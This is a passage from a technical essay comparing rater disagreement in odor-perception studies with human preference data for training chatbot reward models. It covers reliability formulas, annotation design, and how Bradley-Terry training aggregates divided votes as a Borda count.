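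The 54% is whatever the odor and the culture don't explain. The paper's abstract calls it "individual variability or personal taste", but Arshamian and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that it includes noise as well as taste. If the retest correlation of 0.31 from New York applied here, about 17 of the 54 points would be stable taste and 37 would be noise. This estimate is rough because comparing ten odors side by side is a different task from rating them one at a time.

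The researchers chose ten odors whose average ratings in New York ranged from unpleasant to pleasant. Including both extremes makes people appear to agree more than they would on a random selection of odors. This probably explains much of the gap between the 41% for the odor here and the 24% calculated above for the New York ratings.

Culture may matter somewhat more for qualities of a smell other than pleasantness. In *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, 909 people in 16 regions rated odors on 12 scales, including pleasantness, intensity and edibility. Region explained 8% to 10% of the variance, age about 1% or less, and gender 0.3%. Intensity ratings depended more on region than pleasantness ratings did.

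The effect of experience within a culture is harder to determine. *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population* reports that perfume users rated some odors as more pleasant than other people did, and that all of those odors are used in perfumes. People may come to like what they wear, or they may wear perfume because they already like such smells. The direction of causation doesn't matter much for prediction. Asking whether someone wears perfume could be more useful than asking their age, though neither answer can replace that person's own ratings.

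### Causes of disagreement about AI answers

There is no equivalent of a receptor gene to confirm differences between people who compare chatbot answers. Researchers have instead looked for the causes of disagreement in the answers themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of paired answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, with four annotators for each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who scored the two answers separately.

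The researchers counted a pair of answers as divergent if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better than the other.

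They then read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed on the causes, and they agreed moderately well. A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
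| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the AI is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than their mistakes, whereas the usual practice is to treat dissent as noise. In one pair, the two answers to whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and it's easy to see why people would disagree about which was better.

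The table is good evidence that annotators had sensible reasons to disagree, but weaker evidence that their preferences are stable, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers. An annotator who chose the 356-word answer may always want more detail, or may have been in less of a hurry that day. The 39% and 24% include both kinds of disagreement, and the study reports no repeated judgments that could separate the two.

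### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far, the calculations have treated each rating as a preference plus some noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't reflect a preference the rater already had. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.) They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. This suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway.

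Ghafouri's team distinguishes this from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a judgment partly reflects what the person cares about, but it may change next time if different considerations come to mind. One annotator scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

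Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, where the same person gave identical exchanges scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these cases as having no preference behind them, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as failures of the rating process, such as careless reading, and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. In one case, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

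These percentages describe only cases that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues use the content of an exchange to decide whether a preference was absent or constructed, then report that content strongly predicts the classification. A score may also depend on the alternatives, so a plain greeting could deserve 100 next to a worse reply and 50 next to a better one.

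The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also uncertain. The paper reports 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, each pair scored by one person, and 136 of them (20%) had scores that differed by 15 points or more. It also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. For both figures to be right, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least 59 points on average, but the 44 identical cases averaged 35.

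In PluriHarms, the team's second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

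Averaging over a large panel cancels random noise, but results from Ghafouri's team suggest that it can preserve a bias that comes from people with no firm view. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

However, the limits of the scale may explain some of this result. Someone who rates every request above 90 can't give two of them ratings more than 10 points apart, so they will look consistent even if they are careless. Someone who uses the middle of the scale has much more room to vary. A filter for consistency could therefore remove lenient raters instead of careless ones, much as a screening test for odor panelists can exclude people with an unusual sense of smell.

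### Asking the same people twice

There is little direct evidence on whether people repeat their choices between AI answers. Ghafouri's team notes that in most preference datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare pairs of answers to study how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. In a small retest three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

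With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, but suppose it is 68%. If everyone leans toward one answer in each pair and chooses it with probability $p$, they make the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. So people would go against their own leaning one time in five. Two annotators with the same leanings would also agree only 68% of the time, so a dataset could show 32% disagreement even if its annotators didn't differ at all.

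A researcher can therefore detect lasting differences by comparing how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. For one pair of answers, let $p_j$ be the probability that person $j$ chooses the first answer. Let $W$ be the chance that a person chooses the same answer twice, and $B$ the chance that two different people choose the same answer. Then

$$W = E[p_j^2 + (1-p_j)^2], \qquad B = E[p_j]^2 + (1-E[p_j])^2$$

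$$W - B = 2\,\text{Var}(p_j)$$

If everyone has the same probability, the variance is zero, people agree with themselves no more often than with others, and all the disagreement is noise. If $W$ is 68% and $B$ is 60%, the variance is 0.04, so people's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the people always choose the first answer and half always choose the second, $W$ is 100% and $B$ is 50%.

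MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair, so a researcher can estimate $B$ from them, but not $W$, which requires repeated judgments. The researcher can still test whether annotators differ consistently on a broad quality, such as length, by splitting the pairs in half. If the annotators who favored longer answers in one half also favored them in the other, that preference is stable, as the taste for abstract paintings was. This test requires a record of who made each judgment, and it won't detect reactions peculiar to one answer.

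*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using repeated judgments for quality control instead. Annotators would label some samples twice, and their contracts would be linked to how often the labels match, on the assumption that a committed annotator will be consistent. This is reasonable for clear-cut comparisons, but a careful annotator may well choose differently the second time when two answers are almost equally good. In the memory study, "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. An annotator could also match their own labels perfectly by always choosing the longer answer.

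Raters who are asked the same question again may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes their preferences look more stable than they are. A longer gap reduces this problem but gives tastes more time to change. Retesting also can't detect differences in how raters interpret a word, such as a private meaning of "warm". A rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, but will be answering a different question from raters who read it as "emotionally supportive".

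None of these problems justifies leaving out repeats, which don't have to add much work. The calculation for smell used only 20 repeated molecules.

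## Which questions to ask raters, and how many raters to ask

Avery Gilbert objected to the short DREAM word list, which lacks "sandalwood". The objection applies whether a model is trained to predict the panel mean, individual ratings or the spread of ratings, because a dataset has none of these for a word raters weren't asked about.

Kampakis and Rovai state this limit as a computer-checked theorem. A rule can recover a measure from records only if cases that differ on the measure also have different records. Suppose a list describes two smells identically, as "sweet" and "fruity", but people enjoy one and find the other cloying. No formula applied to the list can identify the one people enjoy. A second theorem is that a list of $k$ yes-or-no words can distinguish at most $2^k$ kinds of smell, about a million for 20 words, however many raters contribute. This bound applies when the list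 keeps a single yes or no for each word. A record of the share of raters who said yes can take many more values, which is another reason to keep soft labels.

### How reliability grows with the number of raters

Extra raters do make the average answer to a given question more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the rate. If two single raters correlate at $\rho$ across items, the averages of two separate panels of $n$ raters correlate at

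$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The variance of one person's ratings splits into a share $\rho$ from the item averages and a share $1-\rho$ from everything else. Averaging $n$ raters keeps the first part and divides the second by $n$. The item averages' share is then $\rho/(\rho + (1-\rho)/n)$, which equals the expression above.

A value of 0.2 is close to the earlier estimate for the principal odor map's panel. The last row of the table gives the ceiling for a perfect model, calculated with the square-root rule from the first section.

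| Raters | 1 | 5 | 15 | 49 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability when $\rho = 0.2$ | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Highest possible correlation | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The first 14 extra raters add 0.59 to the reliability, and the next 34 add only 0.13.

A researcher can also solve the formula for the number of raters to hire. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes $3(1-\rho)/\rho$ raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, uses this rule after a pilot in which people rate 30 drawings. The pilot led to 12 raters per drawing, the number the rule gives when $\rho$ is 0.2.

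Some questions about AI answers need far more raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated chatbot answers about mental health. A single expert's reliability was 0.269 across all the questions, but only 0.087 on how well an answer handled boundaries and ethical disclaimers. By the formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take 11 experts across all the questions and 42 on boundaries and disclaimers. The study attributes much of the disagreement to different principled positions on what an AI should do for a patient, so 42 experts would give a stable average but would still disagree as much as the original three.

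### Reading a model's score against its ceiling

A model's correlation with human ratings means little until we know how reliable the ratings are. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model estimated how safe streets look from images, and its estimates correlated at 0.262 with people's ratings of the same images. Each image had 7.4 ratings on average, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.54 for the average rating, so even a perfect model would have reached a correlation of only 0.737. The model reached about 36% of that maximum, so noise in the ratings lowered its score but doesn't explain most of the gap between 0.262 and a perfect correlation of 1.

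*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a similar ceiling for data in which some items get noisier ratings than others, as is common in subjective datasets.

### Where two odor lists disagree

Kampakis and Rovai measured how well the trade lists GoodScents and Leffingwell agree on their 2,225 shared molecules. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, had a median of 0.413 across the shared words. They also assumed that each molecule has a hidden score in each list for a word such as "fruity", and that the list includes the word when the score passes a threshold. The median correlation between the two lists' hidden scores was 0.795. They take the gap between this correlation and kappa as evidence that the lists differ mainly in their thresholds.

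A difference in threshold can lower kappa a lot. Suppose two lists rank 100 molecules by fruitiness in the same order, but the label "fruity" covers the top 10 in one list and the top 40 in the other. The labels match for 70 molecules, and we'd expect 58 matches by chance, so kappa is only 0.29.

A gap like the one between 0.413 and 0.795 can arise even when the thresholds are the same. If a word applied to exactly 5% of molecules in both lists and the hidden scores correlated at 0.8, kappa would be only about 0.47, because many molecules near the threshold would fall on different sides of it. The actual thresholds for the typical word were only about a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

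Better evidence comes from molecules that have a given word in only one of the two lists. If the thresholds matched, each list would account for about half of these molecules. The imbalance was large for 36 of 109 words, by a standard that test makers use to find biased exam questions. "Rum", "gasoline" and "chamomile" were among the most imbalanced. One list also tended to use words more freely for molecules with few descriptors, and the other for molecules with many. A developer who merges the lists therefore can't fix the problem with one overall correction, or even with one per word.

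Before analyzing another pair of lists, which shared 834 molecules and 158 words, Kampakis and Rovai wrote down four predictions. Three held, including that the hidden scores would be highly correlated (the correlation was 0.835). The fourth, that neither list would apply words much more often than the other, was far off. Among the cases where only one list applied a word to a molecule, one list accounted for about four times as many as the other. Lists can therefore differ in their overall threshold for applying words, as well as in their thresholds for particular words.

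### What a pleasantness question adds

Kampakis and Rovai then asked how much of the similarity between smells these records capture. They measured how alike two molecules smell by correlating their average ratings on the 20 descriptors in the Keller-Vosshall data. The reliability of this measure limits any model's score to about 0.90.

| Information about each molecule | Correlation with similarity | Share of the ceiling |
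| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural fingerprints (which small fragments it contains) | 0.131 | 14.6% |
| Full set of structural features | 0.296 | 32.9% |
| Structural features plus every label in both trade lists | 0.306 | 33.9% |
| Average pleasantness rating | 0.492 | 54.6% |
| Average intensity rating | 0.130 | 14.5% |
| Average familiarity rating | 0.105 | 11.7% |

For the last three rows, half of the 55 people supplied these ratings and the other half supplied the descriptor profiles. Adding all the expert labels to structure improved the result by one percentage point. A single question about pleasantness did much better than structure and the expert labels combined.

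These percentages are shares of a correlation. Structure and labels explain about 11% of the reliably measurable variance in the similarity between smells, and pleasantness explains about 30%, so most of it remains unexplained either way.

Pleasantness may have done well only because both sets of ratings came from the same study and used the same sliders. To check this, the researchers built a substitute pleasantness measure from words in Dravnieks's 1985 atlas, contrasting "fragrant" with "sickening", "putrid", "rancid" and "fecal". On the 64 molecules common to all the sources, the substitute reached 57.1% of the ceiling, compared with 28.3% for structure and labels.

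The abstract describes the winning information as "one pleasantness rating per molecule", but it is an average over about 27 people. One person's rating does much worse:

| Raters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured share of the ceiling | 16.4% | 25.9% | 39.2% | 45.6% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Estimate from Spearman-Brown | 15.5% | 30.6% | 38.0% | 46.4% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

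The second row is a rough calculation. It uses $\rho = 0.26$, which the figures in the previous section imply for pleasantness, and is scaled to match the measured value at 27 raters. It assumes that the share grows in proportion to reliability rather than to its square root, because similarity depends on how far apart two molecules' ratings are, and noise weakens such comparisons more. The estimates are close to the measured values except at three raters, and they suggest that an unlimited panel would reach only about 60%.

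Kampakis and Rovai recommend 15 to 20 raters because adding more brings only small gains. If the calculation is right, this number depends on how closely pairs of raters agree about pleasantness, so a question on which people agree less would need a larger panel.

They also tried to infer pleasantness from the trade labels. The inferred values correlated at 0.457 with the panel's average and reached 16.6% of the ceiling, about the same as one person's rating. Their conclusion that pleasantness "must be measured rather than inferred" is too strong as a general rule, because the result depends on the quality of the inference. The best DREAM model predicted average pleasantness from chemistry with a correlation of 0.71, which by the same rough calculation would be worth about three raters. But people still had to rate the pleasantness of hundreds of other molecules to train that model.

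The main result relies on a single dataset, and the replication used only 64 molecules. The similarity measure reflects how people use 20 particular words, which may differ from how similar they find two smells. The two trade lists draw on some of the same literature, so they could agree more than independent experts would. None of the structural features came from a model trained on smell, such as the principal odor map. The researchers could not test whether better-matched labels improve a working model, because only four words appeared often enough in both lists and an independent panel.

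### Reliable within a study, different in the next

A reliable average can still be specific to one study. In a July 2026 audit, Huang and Sun found split-half reliabilities of 0.743 for the Keller-Vosshall panel and 0.855 for the Bierling panel. But for the 63 molecules common to both studies, the distances between molecules, based on intensity, pleasantness and familiarity, correlated at only 0.331 across the studies (95% interval 0.204 to 0.507).

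Noise can't explain a figure that low. The Spearman-Brown correction raises the split-half values to about 0.85 and 0.92 for the full panels, so two studies that measured the same thing should correlate at nearly 0.9. Huang and Sun don't identify the cause, but the studies differed in participants, rating scales and dilutions. Dilution is an obvious possible cause because it changes intensity, one of the three ratings.

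They also tested MoLFormer and ChemBERTa, two general chemistry models trained on large collections of molecules. The distances between molecules in these models correlated with the human distances at only 0.02 in the Keller-Vosshall data and at 0.12 to 0.13 in the Bierling data. The correlations for conventional chemical features ranged from 0.03 to 0.16 across the two datasets. Adding MoLFormer to the conventional features left the average error in predicting the Keller-Vosshall intensity ratings at 13.4 points.

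The human distances were reliable within each panel, so noisy ratings are unlikely to explain the weak match. However, matching every distance at once is a demanding test, and a model that fails it can still predict one attribute well. The result also applies only to general-purpose chemistry models.

The same problem affects AI systems that grade text. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 text summaries rated by two panels. One AI grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI's scores did. Both panels' averages were reliable, so a reliability check on either panel would not have revealed a problem. A developer who reports how well a grader agrees with human ratings therefore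 needs to specify who the raters were.

### Choosing questions about AI answers

The pleasantness result suggests that a developer who asks raters only about qualities such as accuracy and clarity may not be able to work out which answer people prefer. MultiPref avoids this problem because its annotators compared answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference and its strength (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Quality ratings may predict preferences between chatbot answers better than odor words predict pleasantness, and a developer can check how well they do so with a dataset that includes both ratings and preferences.

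Asking raters only for an overall preference loses information. If one rater rejects an answer because it is too long and another because it contains an error, the two records are identical. A developer who later wants to correct a bias toward long answers can't tell which rejections were about length.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer may show which judgments to trust. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The retest had only 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but the question takes only a moment to answer.

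Developers who merge datasets also have to watch for different labeling thresholds, which can arise even if the same kind of people did the rating. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people, say 10%, would call a certain remark harmful. A dataset with one annotator per item will label it harmful 10% of the time. A dataset that records the majority vote of three annotators will do so with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or 2.8% of the time. A model trained on both would get conflicting labels for similar remarks because the voting rules differ. The best precaution is to keep the individual votes and have both groups of raters judge some of the same items. The differences between the odor lists could be measured only because the lists had molecules in common.

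### More raters per item or more items

Every extra rating of an old item uses money that could have paid for a rating of a new one. If a developer only wants the average rating of a chatbot's answers, new items are the better purchase. Suppose $K$ people each rate the same $N$ answers. In the notation of the first section, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(b)}{K} + \frac{\text{Var}(p)+\text{Var}(e)}{NK}$$

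If every answer has its own raters, the middle term becomes $\text{Var}(b)/(NK)$. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 ratings. It assumes ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and uses the variance shares for odor pleasantness from the previous section.

| Answers | Ratings per answer | Different people | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 points |
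| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 7.1 points |

The number of different raters matters as well as the number of ratings per item. Collecting one rating per answer is the best design here if a different person rates each answer, and the worst if one person rates them all, because that person's habits then affect every rating.

The choice is harder when the target is the spread of opinion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated contests between two models, using distributions fitted to real ratings. One model's answers followed the same distribution as people's, and the other's followed that distribution with 30% of it replaced by random noise. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings at which a statistical test could detect that the first model was better. One score compared majority votes, and another, total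 variation, compared the full distribution of answers.

| What people judged | Score | Total ratings needed | Raters per item, lowest p-value | Raters per item, narrowest interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity of comments | Majority vote | 2,500 | 1 | 1 |
| | Distribution | 1,000 | 120 | 5 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Majority vote | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| | Distribution | 500 | 80 | 7 |
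| Offensiveness across 21 countries | Majority vote | 2,500 | 2 | 1 |
| | Distribution | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |

The fourth column gives the number of raters per item at which the test separated the models most clearly, and the last column gives the number at which it estimated the difference between them most precisely. For majority votes, one or two raters per item and as many items as possible work best by both measures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more than ten raters per item for capturing the range of opinion and says that about 1,000 ratings can be enough.

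The larger numbers in the fourth column shouldn't be taken literally. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per item, the test would have only eight comments. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model is equally noisy on every item. A real model may fail only on medical questions, for example, and eight items could easily include none. In the last column, five to seven raters work best for the same score, so the best number also depends on which statistic the researcher cares about.

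The simulation also drew each rating independently, as if nobody rated more than one item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real people along with their rating habits. For comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the majority-vote score then needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated, the best number of raters for a distribution score rose from 40 to 100. The table of standard errors above shows the same effect, since 20 people who rate everything give a less precise average than 1,000 people who rate one item each.

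Those studies concern testing models, while *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) concerns training them. Kohli used a dataset in which 100 people had labeled each pair of sentences as implication, contradiction or neither. Kohli trained language models on soft labels from smaller groups and measured how much of the improvement over majority labels each group size produced.

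| Raters per item | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the distribution of answers | 81% | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| Predicting which items divide people most | 51% | 74% | 89% | 98% |

A model can learn a typical distribution from small groups of raters, but it needs 20 to 50 raters per item to learn which items are controversial. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly finds that 20 raters are enough to estimate how polarized opinion on an item is. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the money on new items would have worked better.

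The benefit of each additional rater can fall much sooner if the aim is to predict another person's answer. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tested this on three collections of conversations in which raters had labeled the emotions. Knowing one other rater's label improved the prediction of a held-out rater's label, and knowing a second added only 32% to 38% as much improvement as the first.

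Public preference data from Arena, a site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, cover many prompts with very few raters per prompt. For pairs of chatbots with at least 200 clear verdicts, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that over 99.9% of the prompts had a single judgment. Collecting one judgment per prompt is efficient for ranking chatbots by average preference, but it can't show whether a second visitor would have made the same choice. A developer who can afford 10,000 judgments could collect 9,000 this way and use the other 1,000 to have 20 raters judge each of 50 prompts, which would be enough to estimate how often people disagree.

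## What pairwise comparisons can tell a reward model about disagreement

Odor panels rated smells on a scale, but most reward models learn from choices between two answers. A choice shows which answer a rater preferred. It doesn't show by how much, or whether the rater would choose the same way again. To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modeling. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

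$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the percentages.

Training uses the log loss from the first section. The loss for each vote is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score. If a share $p$ of voters choose A and A's score minus B's is $d$, the slope of the average loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, so $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a 60/40 vote, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41.

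The gap is larger if the developer trains on majority votes instead of single votes. When 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three random raters prefers it 64.8% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.61. The gap would grow without limit as the panel got larger.

Even a score difference of 0.41 can have a large effect on a chatbot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that an ideally trained chatbot gives an answer with probability proportional to the original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a chatbot gave A and B equally often before training, and $\beta$ is 10. The odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it now gives A 98% of the time. Whether this is good depends on what the 40% who voted for B were like.

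### Three populations behind a 60/40 vote

The table shows three populations that all vote 60/40.

| Population | Single votes for A | Two different raters disagree | A rater disagrees with their own earlier vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always choose A, and 80% have no preference and pick at random | 60% | 48% | 40% |

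If a chatbot nearly always gives A, 40% of people in the first population get the answer they like less, while nobody in the third minds. Yet the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41 in all three populations, and a better model couldn't distinguish them because their single votes are identical. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves in general that anonymous single votes reveal the overall share for each answer, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many raters had no preference.

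The difference between the last two columns shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, as the section on stable disagreement explained. It is 48 points in the first row, 0 in the second and 8 in the third. Repeated comparisons alone don't show how many people have no preference, because someone who is indifferent produces the same votes as someone who wavers evenly. Counting the indifferent raters requires giving everyone the option of declining to choose.

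Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated data with up to 64 repeated votes per pair of answers. Their measure of lasting disagreement runs from 0 to 1, and its standard error can be as large as 0.12 even with 64 votes. Few developers could afford that many votes for every pair, so most would have to pool repeated votes from many pairs and estimate their average disagreement.

Recording who cast each vote is easier. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard estimation methods can't recover the variance of people's preferences from anonymous votes, then shows how to estimate it from two votes by the same person, even on different questions. The method trains a second model to predict the probability that one person would make both of two given choices. If a person prefers A with probability $p$, applying this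 model to the same choice twice gives an estimate of the average of $p^2$ across people. Subtracting the square of the average $p$ leaves the variance. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the estimate depends on how well the model extrapolates from pairs of different questions to a repeated one.

### Why the scores follow a Borda count

With more than two answers, disagreement can also affect which one scores highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they were following. They prove that standard training combines votes across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it would win against each of the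 others.

The proof is short. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each answer's score is zero, which requires the model's predicted wins for that answer to equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

The sums run over all the answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every answer, so an answer that wins more votes must have a higher score. This assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

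Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count and average utility give different results. Utility here means how much an answer is worth to a person, on a scale that can be compared between people. Three equally common types of reader judge a short, a medium and a long summary. The last two rows assume that each reader always votes for the summary with the higher utility and picks at random when two are equal.

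| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility to the first type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to the second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to the third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the reward model scores it highest. If readers vote noisily, with each type following its own Bradley-Terry model as Shirali's team assumes, the medium summary still comes first but wins only 50.3% of votes against each alternative.

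Votes don't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan's team gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 points, but it loses the vote 80 to 20, so training discourages it.

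If the low-income students gained only 2 points each, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4, but the votes would be the same. No method could therefore distinguish these cases using only the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons can't identify average utility in general. They also show that Borda count and average utility agree when people's departures from the average are distributed in the same way for every answer and are unrelated between answers. The two can disagree when some answers are more divisive than others.

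A Borda count also depends on which answers the developer included. In another of Shirali's examples, two answers are almost tied, but one does better against a third. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% changes which of the two gets the higher score, even though nobody's preferences have changed. To find out how often this might happen, the researchers estimated the preferences of political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option came up could reorder the options for 306 questions (20%) and change the top option for 136. The 20% is only a rough guide for chatbot answers, because it comes from survey options. But near-duplicates are common among chatbot answers, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of paraphrases in a dataset can affect the scores.

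*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the Borda result as one case of a general pattern in which every loss function acts as a rule for combining people's preferences. For example, training on majority verdicts gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Identifying the rule a loss applies does not establish whether that rule is fair.

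### Recovering the average from unanimous votes

A developer who knows each rater's type can recover average utility by training only on the pairs where all the types agree. Suppose A is worth 3 points more than B to one type of rater and 1 point less to another, and each type votes according to its own Bradley-Terry model. The first type chooses A 95% of the time and the second 27%. Pooling the votes gives A 61%, which implies a score gap of 0.45, although the true average gap is 1.

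If we now take one vote from each type, both choose A with probability 0.256 and both choose B with probability 0.035. The ratio is 7.4, or $e^2$. Each type's odds of choosing A are $e$ raised to its gap, so multiplying the odds adds the gaps, and $3 - 1 = 2$. Dividing this sum by the number of types gives the correct average gap of 1.

Shirali's team tested this with three simulated types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. Standard reward learning agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, while training only on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9%. The team also proves that, with more than three types, a loss that trains a chatbot directly on raters' votes can be guaranteed to find the best average only if it ignores split votes.

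The method relies on raters' choices being noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Under that formula, raters with stronger preferences choose their preferred answer more consistently, so their consistency shows how strong their preferences are. If every rater always chose the answer they preferred, two types of rater with opposite preferences would never agree, and there would be nothing to train on.

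### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan's team proposes a distributional reward model, in which an answer's range of scores represents how its value varies with the hidden context. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that A beats B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

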